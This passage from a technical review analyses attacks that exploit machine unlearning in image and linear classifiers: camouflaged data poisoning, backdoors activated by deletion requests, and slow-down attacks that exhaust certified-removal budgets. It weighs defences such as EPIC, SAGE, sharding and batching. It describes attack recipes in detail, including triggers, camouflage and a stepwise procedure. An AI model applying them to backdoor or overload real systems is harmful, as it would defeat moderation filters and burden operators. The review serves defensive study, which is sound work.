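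Di and colleagues therefore expect their attack to work against any approximate method with a proven guarantee. They had the resources to test only one approximate method, amnesiac unlearning, which has no such guarantee. The poisoning worked in two of five trials, and the camouflage worked in both of those. But accuracy was only 72 to 77 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for a clean model, so an operator would have had good reason not to release the model. Di and colleagues did not test sharded training, which would spread the poison and the camouflage over separate models.

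Li and colleagues' attack on language models also causes harm when the operator carries out the deletion request properly. In camouflaged poisoning, however, the harm comes from planted pictures that stay in the training set, where the operator can look for them.

The argument also takes the operator's training procedure, A, as given. If A includes a step that removes or neutralises poison, the retrained model may be safe, and exact unlearning will then produce a safe model too. The attacker must also be able to compute suitable gradients and have the camouflage deleted without the poison.

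### Access to gradients

Di and colleagues' attacker needs gradients from a trained copy of the model, and they describe a black-box version as an open question.

To prepare the poison, Geiping and colleagues' method uses only the pictures that the attacker alters and one trained network, which can be public but needs to be similar to the operator's. In a standard test with 1 per cent poison, pictures prepared on a ResNet-18 fooled 45 per cent of ResNet-18 models and 36 per cent of MobileNetV2 models, but only 8 per cent of VGG-11 models. Preparing them on a mixture of all three types raised the figure for VGG-11 to 35 per cent.

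Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing how. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but was the top prediction in only one. An attack on a filter that classifies inputs as "safe" or "unsafe" succeeds only if the filter's top prediction is wrong.

Camouflage is more demanding because the attacker computes it on a model that has already trained on the poison. The attacker therefore needs at least a rough copy of the operator's dataset. Di and colleagues report that complete attacks can carry over from one type of network to another, but they ran only three trials for each pair of network types. Some later designs that use a trigger, including *ReVeil* (2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), don't need access to the operator's model.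 In the latter, the attacker prepares the attack on substitute models.

The attack also has to work when the operator trains on only some of the uploads. Di and colleagues simulated this by removing equal shares of the poison and the camouflage at random. The whole attack succeeded in four of five trials when they removed 30 per cent of each, but in only one of five when they removed either 10 or 40 per cent. These trials show that the attack can survive such losses, but there are too few to show how reliably.

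### Cleaning the data

People are unlikely to spot the poisoned pictures by looking at them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of poisoned pictures that had altered pixels and correct labels. Filters that flag unusual pictures do little better, since Geiping and colleagues and Di and colleagues both found that a neural network's internal features for the planted pictures were distributed much like those for clean ones.

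Other defences work well against gradient matching. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that only about 8 per cent of the poisoned pictures are responsible for the attack when a model trains from scratch. Early in training, the gradients of these pictures move away from those of the rest of their class and from one another. Their defence, EPIC, repeatedly groups the pictures in each class by gradient and drops any picture that ends up alone in a group.

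In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) clean the pictures instead of discarding them. Their method redraws each picture from a limited set of learned patterns, which removes the attacker's fine alterations. They found that ordinary JPEG compression also stopped the attack but reduced accuracy more. SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, compares each picture with a few that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned.

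The table gives results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, before and after each defence.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC (Yang and colleagues) | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| JPEG compression (Branch and colleagues) | 44% → 0% | 94.8% → 90.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN (Branch and colleagues) | 44% → 0% | 94.8% → 92.8% |
| SAGE (Han and colleagues) | 95% → 5% | 94.9% → 89.9% |

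The rows aren't directly comparable. For example, Han and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 16 in this test, while Yang and colleagues allowed only up to 8. EPIC looked worse in the later studies. Branch and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10 per cent and an accuracy of 85.1 per cent, and Han and colleagues found that it discarded about 40 per cent of the training pictures. SAGE discarded less than 2 per cent, but in its standard setting it needs two confirmed poisoned pictures, and an operator that hasn't yet noticed an attack is unlikely to have any.

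Di and colleagues accept that Yang and colleagues' defence might stop their attack, but reply that their contribution was to show that deletion makes such attacks possible. They add that an attacker could replace gradient matching with any other way of making poison. They demonstrated this with Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned pictures in the model's internal features. Poisoning succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, and camouflaging succeeded in 67 to 78 per cent of those successful trials.

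This reply holds for the attack in general, but Bullseye Polytope is a poor example of a way around the defences. Yang and colleagues reduced its success from 86 to 1 per cent, Branch and colleagues from 46 per cent to zero, and Han and colleagues from at least 95 per cent to zero, all on CIFAR-10. An attacker would need a method that these defences do not stop, and might find one by designing the poison with the defence in mind. Geiping and colleagues did this for ordinary cropping and flipping, and raised their success rate against an operator that uses these techniques from 32.5 to 91 per cent. An attacker might be able to prepare for JPEG compression in a similar way. Yang and colleagues expect that making poison that evades EPIC would take a lot of computation, because the poison's gradients would have to stay close together throughout training.

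None of the defence studies included camouflage, which might confuse a method such as EPIC during the first training run. This matters less when the operator retrains, because the deletion has removed the camouflage and left clean pictures and ordinary poison, which is the situation these studies tested. An operator that fully retrains after a deletion should therefore clean the data again, even if it did so before the original training run. An operator that uses approximate unlearning on the existing weights misses this opportunity.

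### Deleting everything from one contributor

The attacker has to delete the camouflage and leave the poison in place. If one account supplied both, the operator can prevent this by removing all of that account's data whenever its owner asks to delete any of it. The next model then trains on the clean data alone and labels the target correctly. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted camouflage to systems that learn from recorded sequences of actions. They say their attack is unavailable if the provider only lets contributors delete all their data at once.

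This rule is easy to apply, and the operator doesn't have to detect the poison or prove bad intent. But it is harsh on an honest user who wants to remove one embarrassing photograph and keep the rest of their account. A milder version leaves the other pictures on the platform and excludes them only from future training. The operator would still lose some useful data, and an approximate method would have to remove a larger forget set, which could damage the model more. The loss would be greatest on platforms where many active users occasionally delete a post.

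An attacker can get around the rule by using two accounts, one for the poison and one for the camouflage. Deleting the whole second account then activates the poison, and the request doesn't look selective. If the attacker spread the 300 camouflage pictures from the CIFAR-10 experiments evenly across 30 accounts, each would hold only ten.

Connecting the accounts to one another is hard. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network that banned more than 100,000 of them in about six months. More than 70 per cent had no links to any other fake account, so mapping the links between accounts would not have grouped them. *Fawkes* (2020) proposes a benign use of extra accounts, in which people feed misleading pictures to companies that collect photographs for face recognition without permission.

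The attacker may not have to delete all the camouflage. In Di and colleagues' trials on ResNet-18, with 1 per cent poison, cutting the camouflage from 1 to 0.5 per cent reduced its success rate at hiding the poison from 80 to 40 per cent. Deleting half the camouflage accounts could therefore activate some attacks, while the remaining accounts stay open and give the operator no reason to examine them.

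## Backdoors that a deletion switches on

The camouflaged poisoning attack of Di and colleagues makes the model mislabel only one image, chosen in advance, after the deletion, whereas a backdoor makes it mislabel any image that carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attacker who had hidden a backdoor in the moderation filter could add a small white square to any banned picture and get it past the filter, even if the picture didn't exist when the attacker uploaded the poison. People posting their own pictures can easily add the trigger.

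The attack success rate also has a different meaning here. Di and colleagues measured the share of trials in which the attack worked on its one target, whereas backdoor studies measure the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. If camouflage reduces that rate to 20 per cent, about one triggered image in five is still given the attacker's label before any deletion, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep uploading images.

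### What the attacker needs

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs neither the gradients nor the copy of the data that Di and colleagues' attacker relied on. The attacker stamps a faint white square on some pictures and gives them the target label. The camouflage points carry a stronger version of the square but keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the square. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 300 poisoned pictures and 100 camouflage points. Across four datasets, deleting half of the camouflage raised the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points on average, and deleting the rest raised it by another 72.

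The researchers also built a version for a single image and its near copies. Five noisy copies with the wrong label and ten with the correct label were enough to raise the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. In both versions, however, a human inspector could notice that the poisoned images have wrong labels.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, avoided wrong labels and, in one version, poison altogether. The attacker contributes only ordinary pictures, then searches for a trigger and a set of those pictures to delete. The search minimises a weighted sum, calculated on the model after unlearning:

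α · (loss on clean images) + β · (loss on triggered images, using the attacker's label) + γ · (number of deletions)

It is unclear how much of this attack's success depends on the deletion. A pattern optimised against a model can sometimes cause it to make errors without any change to its weights, and the paper gives no success rate for the optimised trigger before the deletion. The comparison attack used both random deletions and a random trigger, so it cannot separate the effect of the deletion from that of the trigger.

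In the other version, the attacker also adds a trigger to a few correctly labelled pictures and later deletes ordinary pictures to strengthen the backdoor. With no camouflage to suppress it, this backdoor already worked 23 to 37 per cent of the time before the deletion. Both versions assume the attacker supplied 10 to 50 per cent of the training data, which rules out most users of a large platform. The main results also assume white-box access. With only query access and 40 per cent of the data, the version without poison succeeded 22 to 65 per cent of the time.

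*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) returned to camouflage and reduced the amount of data the attacker must control. The attacker adapts a public network to similar pictures, then uses influence functions to adjust each camouflage point so that it counteracts the poison more strongly. The attacker needs no access to the operator's model but does need suitable data, for which the researchers set aside a tenth of the training set. The attack also worked with approximate unlearning. On CIFAR-10, two such methods raised the attack's success rate from 22 per cent to 80 and 84 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy by three to four points.

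Deletion can also revive a fading backdoor. When a model continued to train on clean data, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 per cent about 20 epochs (passes through the data) after the poisoning. Deleting the camouflage raised the success rate again, and it stayed above 50 per cent for about 80 epochs. This gives attackers a reason to use deletions against continuously trained systems whose operators run an unlearning method.

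*ReVeil* needs neither a substitute model nor similar data. The attacker makes camouflage by adding faint random noise to triggered pictures and giving them their correct labels. The method requires five camouflage pictures for every poisoned one. Depending on the trigger, the poison was 1 to 10 per cent of the size of the clean dataset, so the attacker had to upload, and later delete, camouflage equal to 5 to 50 per cent of that dataset. An operator would easily notice a deletion request of that size.

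*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* describes an attack called UNCLEAN, which uses no camouflage. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures from the target class and from other classes, all with correct labels, so the model links it only weakly to the target. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the unaltered originals of the poisoned pictures from the other classes. Inspecting the request reveals nothing unusual. On CIFAR-10, five approximate deletion methods raised the attack's success rate from 28 per cent to between 78 and 93 per cent. They also cut accuracy on the deleted pictures from 79 per cent to at most 18 per cent. Full retraining would do this only if few similar pictures remained, and the paper includes no test of it.

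*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, from July 2026, describes an attack that uses correct labels throughout and deletes only pictures that the attacker contributed and the model trained on. The attacker trains one network to make triggers and another to make camouflage, while simulating the deletion on a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted about 1,500 camouflage points but deleted only 250.

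With gradient ascent, this deletion raised the success rate from 13 to 88 per cent but lowered accuracy by ten points. Deleting 250 random pictures from a clean model lowered accuracy by seven points, so most of the loss came from the unlearning method. A careful operator would probably have rejected that method. The researchers also ran the update with the unaltered originals of the 250 camouflage points, and the success rate still rose to 37 per cent. About a third of the increase therefore did not depend on removing the camouflage.

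The table compares the designs on CIFAR-10. Each row's figures come from the unlearning method listed first, and the shares are percentages of the training set.

| Attack | Access assumed | Poisoned | Deleted | Success before → after | Accuracy before → after | Unlearning methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% → 77.7% | 86.8% → 87.0% | Full retraining; sharded training |
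| Liu, Wang and colleagues, no poison | Full model; unlearning method; 10% of the data | 0% | 2.1% | Not reported → 72.3% | 91.0% → 87.1% | First-order; two other approximate methods |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, with poison | Same | 1% | 1.6% | 37.4% → 58.4% | 90.8% → 86.1% | First-order; sharded training |
| Huang, Mao and Zhong | Similar data; public model | 1.2% | 0.4% | 21.9% → 100% | 93.3% → 93.5% | Full retraining; sharded training; three approximate methods |
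| *ReVeil*, average of four triggers | None | 1–10%* | 5–50%* | 17.9% → 99.3% | 82.2% → about 80% | Exact unlearning only |
| *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* | Part of the data; substitute model | About 5% | Not stated | 28.3% → 92.7% | 70.8% → 70.2%† | Fisher forgetting; four other approximate methods |
| *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* | Similar data; substitute model | 1% | 0.5% | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% | Gradient ascent; one other approximate method; sharded training |

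\* Relative to the clean data alone. † Measured on the retained data.

### Why detectors miss a suppressed backdoor

Most backdoor detectors look for the effect a working trigger has on a model. For each class, Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. STRIP overlays other images on a suspicious input. This normally changes the model's answer, but a strong trigger keeps it the same. Beatrix checks whether an input produces unusual correlations between the model's internal features.

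Camouflage weakens all these signs because the trigger rarely changes the model's answer. A clean scan can therefore describe the current model accurately, but it doesn't apply to the model the operator will have after a deletion.

More camouflage made the backdoor harder to detect in *ReVeil*'s CIFAR-10 tests with a small checkerboard trigger. All three detectors found the backdoor when there was one camouflage point per poisoned picture. STRIP and Neural Cleanse missed it at three per picture. Beatrix missed it at four, where its score of 7.01 was just below the threshold of about 7.4.

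Only two of the six papers ran detectors or repairs on the model after the deletion.

| Attack | Tests before deletion | Tests after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Neural Cleanse and Randomized Channel Shuffling missed it | None |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two filters for poisoned training data (ABL and BDU) did not stop the later attack | None |
| Huang, Mao and Zhong | Three data filters (Spectre, ABL and D-BR) caught roughly 10–30% of the poison; three model scanners (Neural Cleanse, Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA) missed the backdoor | After full retraining, all three scanners found a simple patch trigger but missed an optimised one |
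| *ReVeil* | STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix missed it, given enough camouflage | None |
| *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* | Neural Cleanse never identified the right class; Cognitive Distillation removed some poison; I-BAU, a repair method, cut the later success rate on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 59% | None |
| *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* | STRIP missed it; the success rate stayed low during pruning | STRIP missed it; pruning removed it only at a large cost in accuracy |

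Zhang and colleagues expected existing detectors to work if the operator reran them after each deletion, although this would take a lot of computation. The results of Huang, Mao and Zhong support this for simple triggers. After full retraining, three repair methods also cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent or less. But with Narcissus, which optimises the trigger to resemble the target class, the rate stayed above 83 per cent after the same repairs. Scanning after each deletion therefore helps, but it may not find the backdoor.

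A clean scan after a deletion also reveals little about whether the model had a backdoor beforehand. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) proposes the reverse design, in which the attacker uses a backdoor and then has it removed through a small deletion request. An operator investigating later would have to examine a saved copy of the model from before the deletion.

### Looking for camouflage in the request

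Zhang and colleagues proposed checking the pictures named in a request before deleting them. Poison and camouflage teach the model conflicting lessons, so it should be less certain about camouflage points than about ordinary training pictures. They measured this uncertainty as

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

where the p values are the probabilities that the model gives to the C classes. The result is 0 when the model is certain. With the white-square trigger and no sharding, the check scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the four datasets, where guessing would score 0.5.

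Huang, Mao and Zhong's camouflage largely evaded this check. They set the check to accept 90 per cent of ordinary pictures, and their attack still succeeded 73 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 after full retraining. At that setting, the check would also flag one ordinary picture in ten, so using it to refuse requests would deny many honest people a valid deletion.

For sharded training, Zhang and colleagues compared the separate models' answers, since the model that trained on a camouflage point should be more confident about it than the others. With three shards, this check cut the success rate of Huang, Mao and Zhong's attack on German traffic signs from 100 to 2 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 only to 92 per cent. With five shards, the rate on traffic signs was 55 per cent. The check can work very well, but operators would need to test it on their own data before relying on it.

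### Sharded training

Sharding spreads the attacker's pictures over several models, and the backdoor works only if enough models learn it to win the vote. Zhang and colleagues tested one, three, five, seven and nine shards, each time adjusting the number of planted pictures until the attack worked about as well as before. The table shows the results for the white-square trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Shards | Poisoned pictures | Camouflage points | Accuracy |
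|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 87.2% |
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 83.2% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 600 | 81.3% |
| 7 | 1,200 | 700 | 79.8% |
| 9 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 78.4% |

With nine shards, the attacker had to plant 2,500 pictures instead of 400. The number of pictures grows roughly in proportion to the number of shards, although the paper's introduction calls the increase exponential. This is likely because each smaller model needs about as many poisoned examples as one large model does.

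This protection lowered accuracy by nearly nine points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on handwritten digits, so sharding looks more attractive for easy tasks. It offers little protection against the single-image attack, which needed only ten poisoned pictures and 20 camouflage points even with nine shards. Saving intermediate versions of each model, the other part of SISA, made little difference to the attack.

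These experiments measure how many pictures an attack needs, because the researchers let the attacker add more whenever sharding hindered the attack. An attacker limited to 400 pictures might have failed against nine shards, but the researchers did not report that test. They also did not examine the formal guarantees that voting can provide.

### Reruns and realistic conditions

Few independent replications exist. The closest substitutes are reruns by researchers presenting a competing attack. These reruns often use different networks or triggers, so differences from the original results are hard to interpret.

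Huang, Mao and Zhong reran the attack of Zhang and colleagues and found it poorly hidden. Before any deletion, it succeeded 37 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 per cent in the original paper. On handwritten digits it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, so the camouflage had almost no effect. Neural Cleanse also detected the backdoor before the deletion on all four datasets. The deletion step worked better, and after full retraining the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

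*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* reruns two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. Both worked best under sharded training, where the operator retrained the affected models. The success rate of Huang, Mao and Zhong's attack, used with a clean-label trigger, rose from 15 to 89 per cent under sharded training but reached only 54 per cent with gradient ascent. For a version of UNCLEAN that deleted only pictures in the training set, the rate rose from 16 to 77 per cent under sharded training and reached 52 and 39 per cent with two approximate unlearning methods.

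Nobody has done a comparable rerun of the July 2026 attack, and one of its results particularly needs repeating. With two shards, deleting 250 of about 1,500 camouflage points, or about a sixth, raised the success rate from 9 to 89 per cent. In Huang, Mao and Zhong's full-retraining tests on CIFAR-10, deleting a fifth of the camouflage raised the rate by only about two percentage points.

Many of the experiments also favour the attacker by fixing the unlearning method in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues normally assumed that the attacker knew which method the operator used. In the no-poison version of their attack, the success rate was 81 to 88 per cent when the attacker prepared for the right method and 68 to 78 per cent when the attacker prepared for the wrong one. Processing the attacker's deletions in a batch with ordinary ones can reduce success further. When Huang, Mao and Zhong processed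 200 camouflage points together with 4,800 ordinary deletions, the success rate dropped from 84 to 20 per cent with one gradient-based method, but only from 80 to 67 per cent with another approximate method. Batching should make little difference under full retraining, because the camouflage is absent from the new training set either way.

All six papers tested only image classifiers, mostly on pictures between 28 and 96 pixels wide. The largest pictures, 224 pixels wide, came from a set of ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, 1 per cent of the training data is 500 pictures, but on a platform that trains on 100 million pictures it would be a million. Souly and colleagues found that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. If the same holds for camouflaged backdoors, an attacker could need only a few hundred pictures even on a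 large platform. None of the six papers tested how the required number grows with the size of the dataset.

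## Keeping attackers from forcing costly retraining

An attacker can also plant data that makes deletion take more computation without making the model less accurate. Operators that can't retrain after every request may choose a deletion method that is usually fast and retrains the model only when necessary. Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can contribute data whose deletion triggers retraining much more often. They compare this slow-down attack to denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it can no longer serve its users.

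### Certified removal

The attack targeted certified removal, a method that meets the (ε, δ) guarantee for approximate unlearning. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) developed it for linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples balance, so no small change in the weights would lower the total loss. Deleting an example upsets this balance. The operator estimates where the new balance lies with an influence function, which predicts how the weights respond when the training data change:

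Δθ = H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the deleted examples, and H describes how the gradient of the total loss changes with the weights. The operator adds Δθ to the current weights.

This update is exact for least-squares regression. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, it leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted data. The operator hides the error by adding random noise to the loss during the original training. The noise can hide only a limited amount of error, so the operator keeps a running upper bound, β, and raises it after every deletion:

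β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

X contains the features of the remaining examples, and γ is a constant that depends on the loss function. Once β exceeds a threshold, the operator retrains from scratch and resets β to zero. The threshold is

β_trigger = σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ)))

where σ is the amount of noise. In Marchant and colleagues' main experiments, σ was 10, ε was 1 and δ was 0.0001, which gives a threshold of about 2.3.

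When Guo and colleagues tested the bound on handwritten digits, the actual error was far smaller than the bound, so the operator may often retrain earlier than necessary. A tighter bound would allow more fast updates between retrainings.

### Using up the error budget

The weight change Δθ appears twice in the formula for β, so a deletion that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction uses up four times as much of the error budget. The attacker prepares examples that have this effect as follows:

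1. Train a model on clean data.
2. Choose some ordinary examples and keep their correct labels.
3. Calculate how far deleting them would move the weights.
4. Alter their features to increase that distance, and cut back any change that exceeds a set limit.
5. Repeat the calculation and the alteration ten times.

Preparing the examples took about nine seconds on one graphics processor. The attacker then contributes them, waits for the operator to train on them, and requests their deletion one at a time.

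Most of the tests used Binary-MNIST, a set of handwritten 3s and 8s. Normally, the operator could handle an average of 132 deletions before retraining. With 20 planted images, the average fell to 8.15, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent. The table shows the results on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Deletions before retraining, normally | Under attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
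| Binary-MNIST (handwritten 3s and 8s) | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| MNIST (all ten digits) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Human activity (sensor signals) | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. An attacker who knew only the type of model and used similar data reduced the figure to 7.88 on Binary-MNIST and 19.0 on MNIST.

The alterations in these tests were fairly large. On Binary-MNIST, the changes to an image could add up to as much as turning 39 of its 784 pixels from black to white. The camouflaged poisoning attack, by comparison, changed each pixel by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. When Marchant and colleagues limited each pixel's change to about 13, the operator could still handle 82 deletions before retraining, and with a limit of about 26 it could handle 49. An attacker whose changes must pass close inspection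 would therefore do much less damage.

### What the attack costs the operator

Marchant and colleagues assume that full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a fast update. If a fast update costs one unit, the average cost of a request on Binary-MNIST is

- normally: (132 + 1,000) / 133 ≈ 8.5 units
- under attack: (8.15 + 1,000) / 9.15 ≈ 110 units

The attack makes deletion take about 13 times as much computation, although this is still only a ninth of what retraining for every request would take. In a longer test with 500 planted images, the attack raised the share of requests that triggered retraining from 0.66 to 7.69 per cent, which increased the computation per request from about 7.6 to 78 units.

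In the attack runs, every request came from the attacker. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, point out that a large real system would receive malicious requests mixed with ordinary ones. If one request in ten were malicious and each kind used up the error budget at the rate measured on Binary-MNIST, the operator would retrain after about 52 requests, at an average cost of about 20 units. To do much more harm, the attacker would have to send a large share of all requests.

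The total burden on the operator also depends on how long each retraining run takes. Guo and colleagues trained their classifier of 3s and 8s in 15.6 seconds. They trained another on a million photographs of scenes in about two minutes, using features from an existing network. Forcing an operator to repeat such short runs does little harm, unless the operator also has to test every new model thoroughly before release.

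### Scattered deletions in sharded training

Sharded training has no error budget to use up, but its savings disappear when deletions reach every shard. If the operator assigns examples to S shards at random, K deletions are expected to affect the following share of them:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, one deletion affects 5 per cent of the shards, 20 deletions affect about 64 per cent and 60 affect about 95 per cent. The attacker doesn't need to alter any data or know which shard holds which example. An honest user who deletes 60 old photographs has the same effect.

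Retraining takes less computation if the operator processes deletions together. By Bourtoule and colleagues' analysis, handling 60 deletions one at a time takes about as much computation as three full retrainings, because each deletion requires retraining on a twentieth of the data. Handling them as a batch takes slightly less than one full retraining.

Keeping each user's data in a single shard would stop one account from affecting every shard, but an attacker could spread the data over many accounts. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to request deletion. In a simulation with photographs of house numbers, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.4 per cent. The method relies on predicting who will make a request, and attackers can behave like ordinary users until they make one. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn that grouping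 people this way could make the model's predictions less fair.

Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but small shards can run short of data. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) tested repeated deletions with up to 20 shards. With 20, each shard held only about 100 examples. The paper advises against using 20 shards when deletions are heavy and recommends five to ten.

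### Repeated deletions in IDSISA

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, presented a version of sharded training meant to limit how many shards a deletion request affects. It groups similar and influential examples together, on the assumption that people will often delete them together. When the operator retrains a shard's model, that model also learns from the outputs of the models for unaffected shards, which helps it recover lost accuracy.

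On CIFAR-10 with ten shards, deleting 500 scattered pictures affected all ten shards under ordinary sharded training and eight under IDSISA. IDSISA cut the update time from 5,210 seconds to 3,720.

Letting the models learn from one another gives attackers a new way to force more retraining. Suppose model A helps to retrain model B, and someone later deletes data from A's shard. Model B may still be influenced by those data, so the operator has to retrain both. If B has since helped to train a third model, that one needs retraining too.

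S K and colleagues tested this with eight consecutive requests, each to delete pictures from a single class. Five requests spread to shards that held none of the deleted data, and two forced the operator to retrain all ten shards. Across the eight requests, the deletions directly required 48 shard retrainings, but the chain reaction raised the total to 61, an increase of about 27 per cent.

These requests were large, one covering 1,200 pictures, so an ordinary user could not have made them. But the researchers chose the sequence in advance, and an attacker who could find out which models had learned from which might cause more retraining with fewer deletions.

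When the researchers alternated these requests with scattered deletions, no chain reactions occurred. The scattered deletions affected nearly every shard, which cleared most of the links between models but required a lot of retraining. Regularly retraining all the shards also clears the links, but doing this after every five requests would add more time than IDSISA saves. The researchers estimate that ten requests would then take 998 minutes in total, compared with 927 for ordinary sharded training and 878 for IDSISA without the resets.

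### Evidence from larger models

The figures for attacks on certified removal apply only to linear classifiers, because Guo and colleagues' guarantee depends on mathematical properties that deep neural networks lack. But many image and text systems use a public network to extract features and train only a linear classifier on private data. An operator can use certified removal on that classifier. The slow-down attack might also work there, but Marchant and colleagues did not test such a system.

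Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, tested computation-heavy deletions on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. Brophy and Lowd's method retrains only the part of a tree where a deletion changes the best question to ask. If a deletion changed the top question in every tree, it would take as much computation as full retraining. They reduced this risk by choosing the top questions at random, so those questions rarely depend on any one example.

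They then simulated a requester who always picked the slowest of 1,000 candidate deletions. The speedup over full retraining was often about a tenth of that for random deletions, but deletion was still more than 50 times faster. This is reassuring, although the requester could choose only from existing data and could not plant examples designed to be slow to delete.

For deep networks, there is more discussion of the threat than measurement of the computation it wastes. *FedUP* (2025) describes participants in federated learning who repeatedly trigger unlearning, using up computing resources and keeping the shared model from converging. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes a burst of deletion requests that makes a large language model forget far more than it should, which harms its users even if each update takes little computation. S K and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Koloskova and others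 that brings certified unlearning to general neural networks by training further on the retained data with added noise. The slow-down results for linear classifiers don't show how such a method would respond to crafted examples.

### Batching and limits per account

The simplest defence is to collect deletion requests and retrain on a fixed schedule. Retraining then takes the same amount of computation in every period, however the attacker designed the data. If the operator retrains once a month and each retraining takes 1,000 units of computation, the schedule takes less computation than certified removal once the operator receives about 118 ordinary requests a month, or about nine malicious ones, based on the Binary-MNIST results. Organisations that receive only a few requests a year, as most did in the European survey, may be able to retrain for each one.

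Batching deletion requests leaves honest requesters' data in the model until the next retraining. The operator still has to retrain by the legal deadline and, if necessary, filter the model's outputs in the meantime. Batching also gives the attacker fewer updated models to react to. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the standard guarantee for sharded training covers only requesters who don't react to the models the operator has already released.

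Batching works less well if the operator still uses fast updates. Under certified removal, the worst-case error bound grows with m² when m examples are deleted together, but only with m when they are deleted one at a time. The practical penalty may be smaller, because in Guo and colleagues' test with batches of ten, the bound calculated from the data grew roughly linearly.

An operator could combine the two approaches by using fast updates until the error budget runs out and then holding further requests for the next scheduled retraining. The attacker could no longer force an early retraining, but could still use up the budget and make everyone else's requests wait.

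Limiting deletions per account would make this attack harder. On Binary-MNIST, about nine malicious deletions are enough to trigger retraining, so a limit of ten per account would not stop an attacker. A limit of two would force the attacker to use about five accounts, but it would also delay many honest users, especially those deleting years of posts.

A more precise defence would limit how much of the error budget each account can use. On Binary-MNIST, an ordinary deletion uses about 0.8 per cent of the budget on average, compared with about 12 per cent for a malicious one. With a limit of 1 per cent, most malicious deletions would have to wait for the scheduled retraining, while a typical user could have one example removed immediately. Attackers could respond by using weaker examples and more accounts. The limit should only postpone deletions, because the legal right to erasure has no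 fixed quota.

### Changing the method or the model

Some unlearning methods run for a fixed number of steps, so crafted data cannot slow them down. Marchant and colleagues warn that the data might instead leave the deletion incomplete or the model in an unpredictable state. A fixed running time can also be long, and Jasiorski and colleagues found that some approximate methods can take longer than retraining. Linear regression and a few other simple models avoid the problem because the operator can calculate the exact result of a deletion in a predictable time.

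Operators who use certified removal can make the model less sensitive to individual examples, for example by strengthening regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. Marchant and colleagues varied the regularisation strength, λ, on Binary-MNIST. The table adds the average computation per request, again assuming that retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 fast updates.

| λ | Accuracy | Deletions before retraining, normal → attack | Cost per request, normal → attack |
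|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 → 0.27 | 98 → 788 |
| 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 → 8.15 | 8.5 → 110 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 → 512 | 1.6 → 2.9 |

Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 made the attack almost harmless but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The attacker also had to plant 600 images instead of 20. With λ at 0.001, increasing the noise added during training tenfold raised the number of deletions under attack from 0.22 to 8.15 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The loss of accuracy can be larger on harder tasks. When Guo and colleagues supported more than 10,000 removals on photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent.

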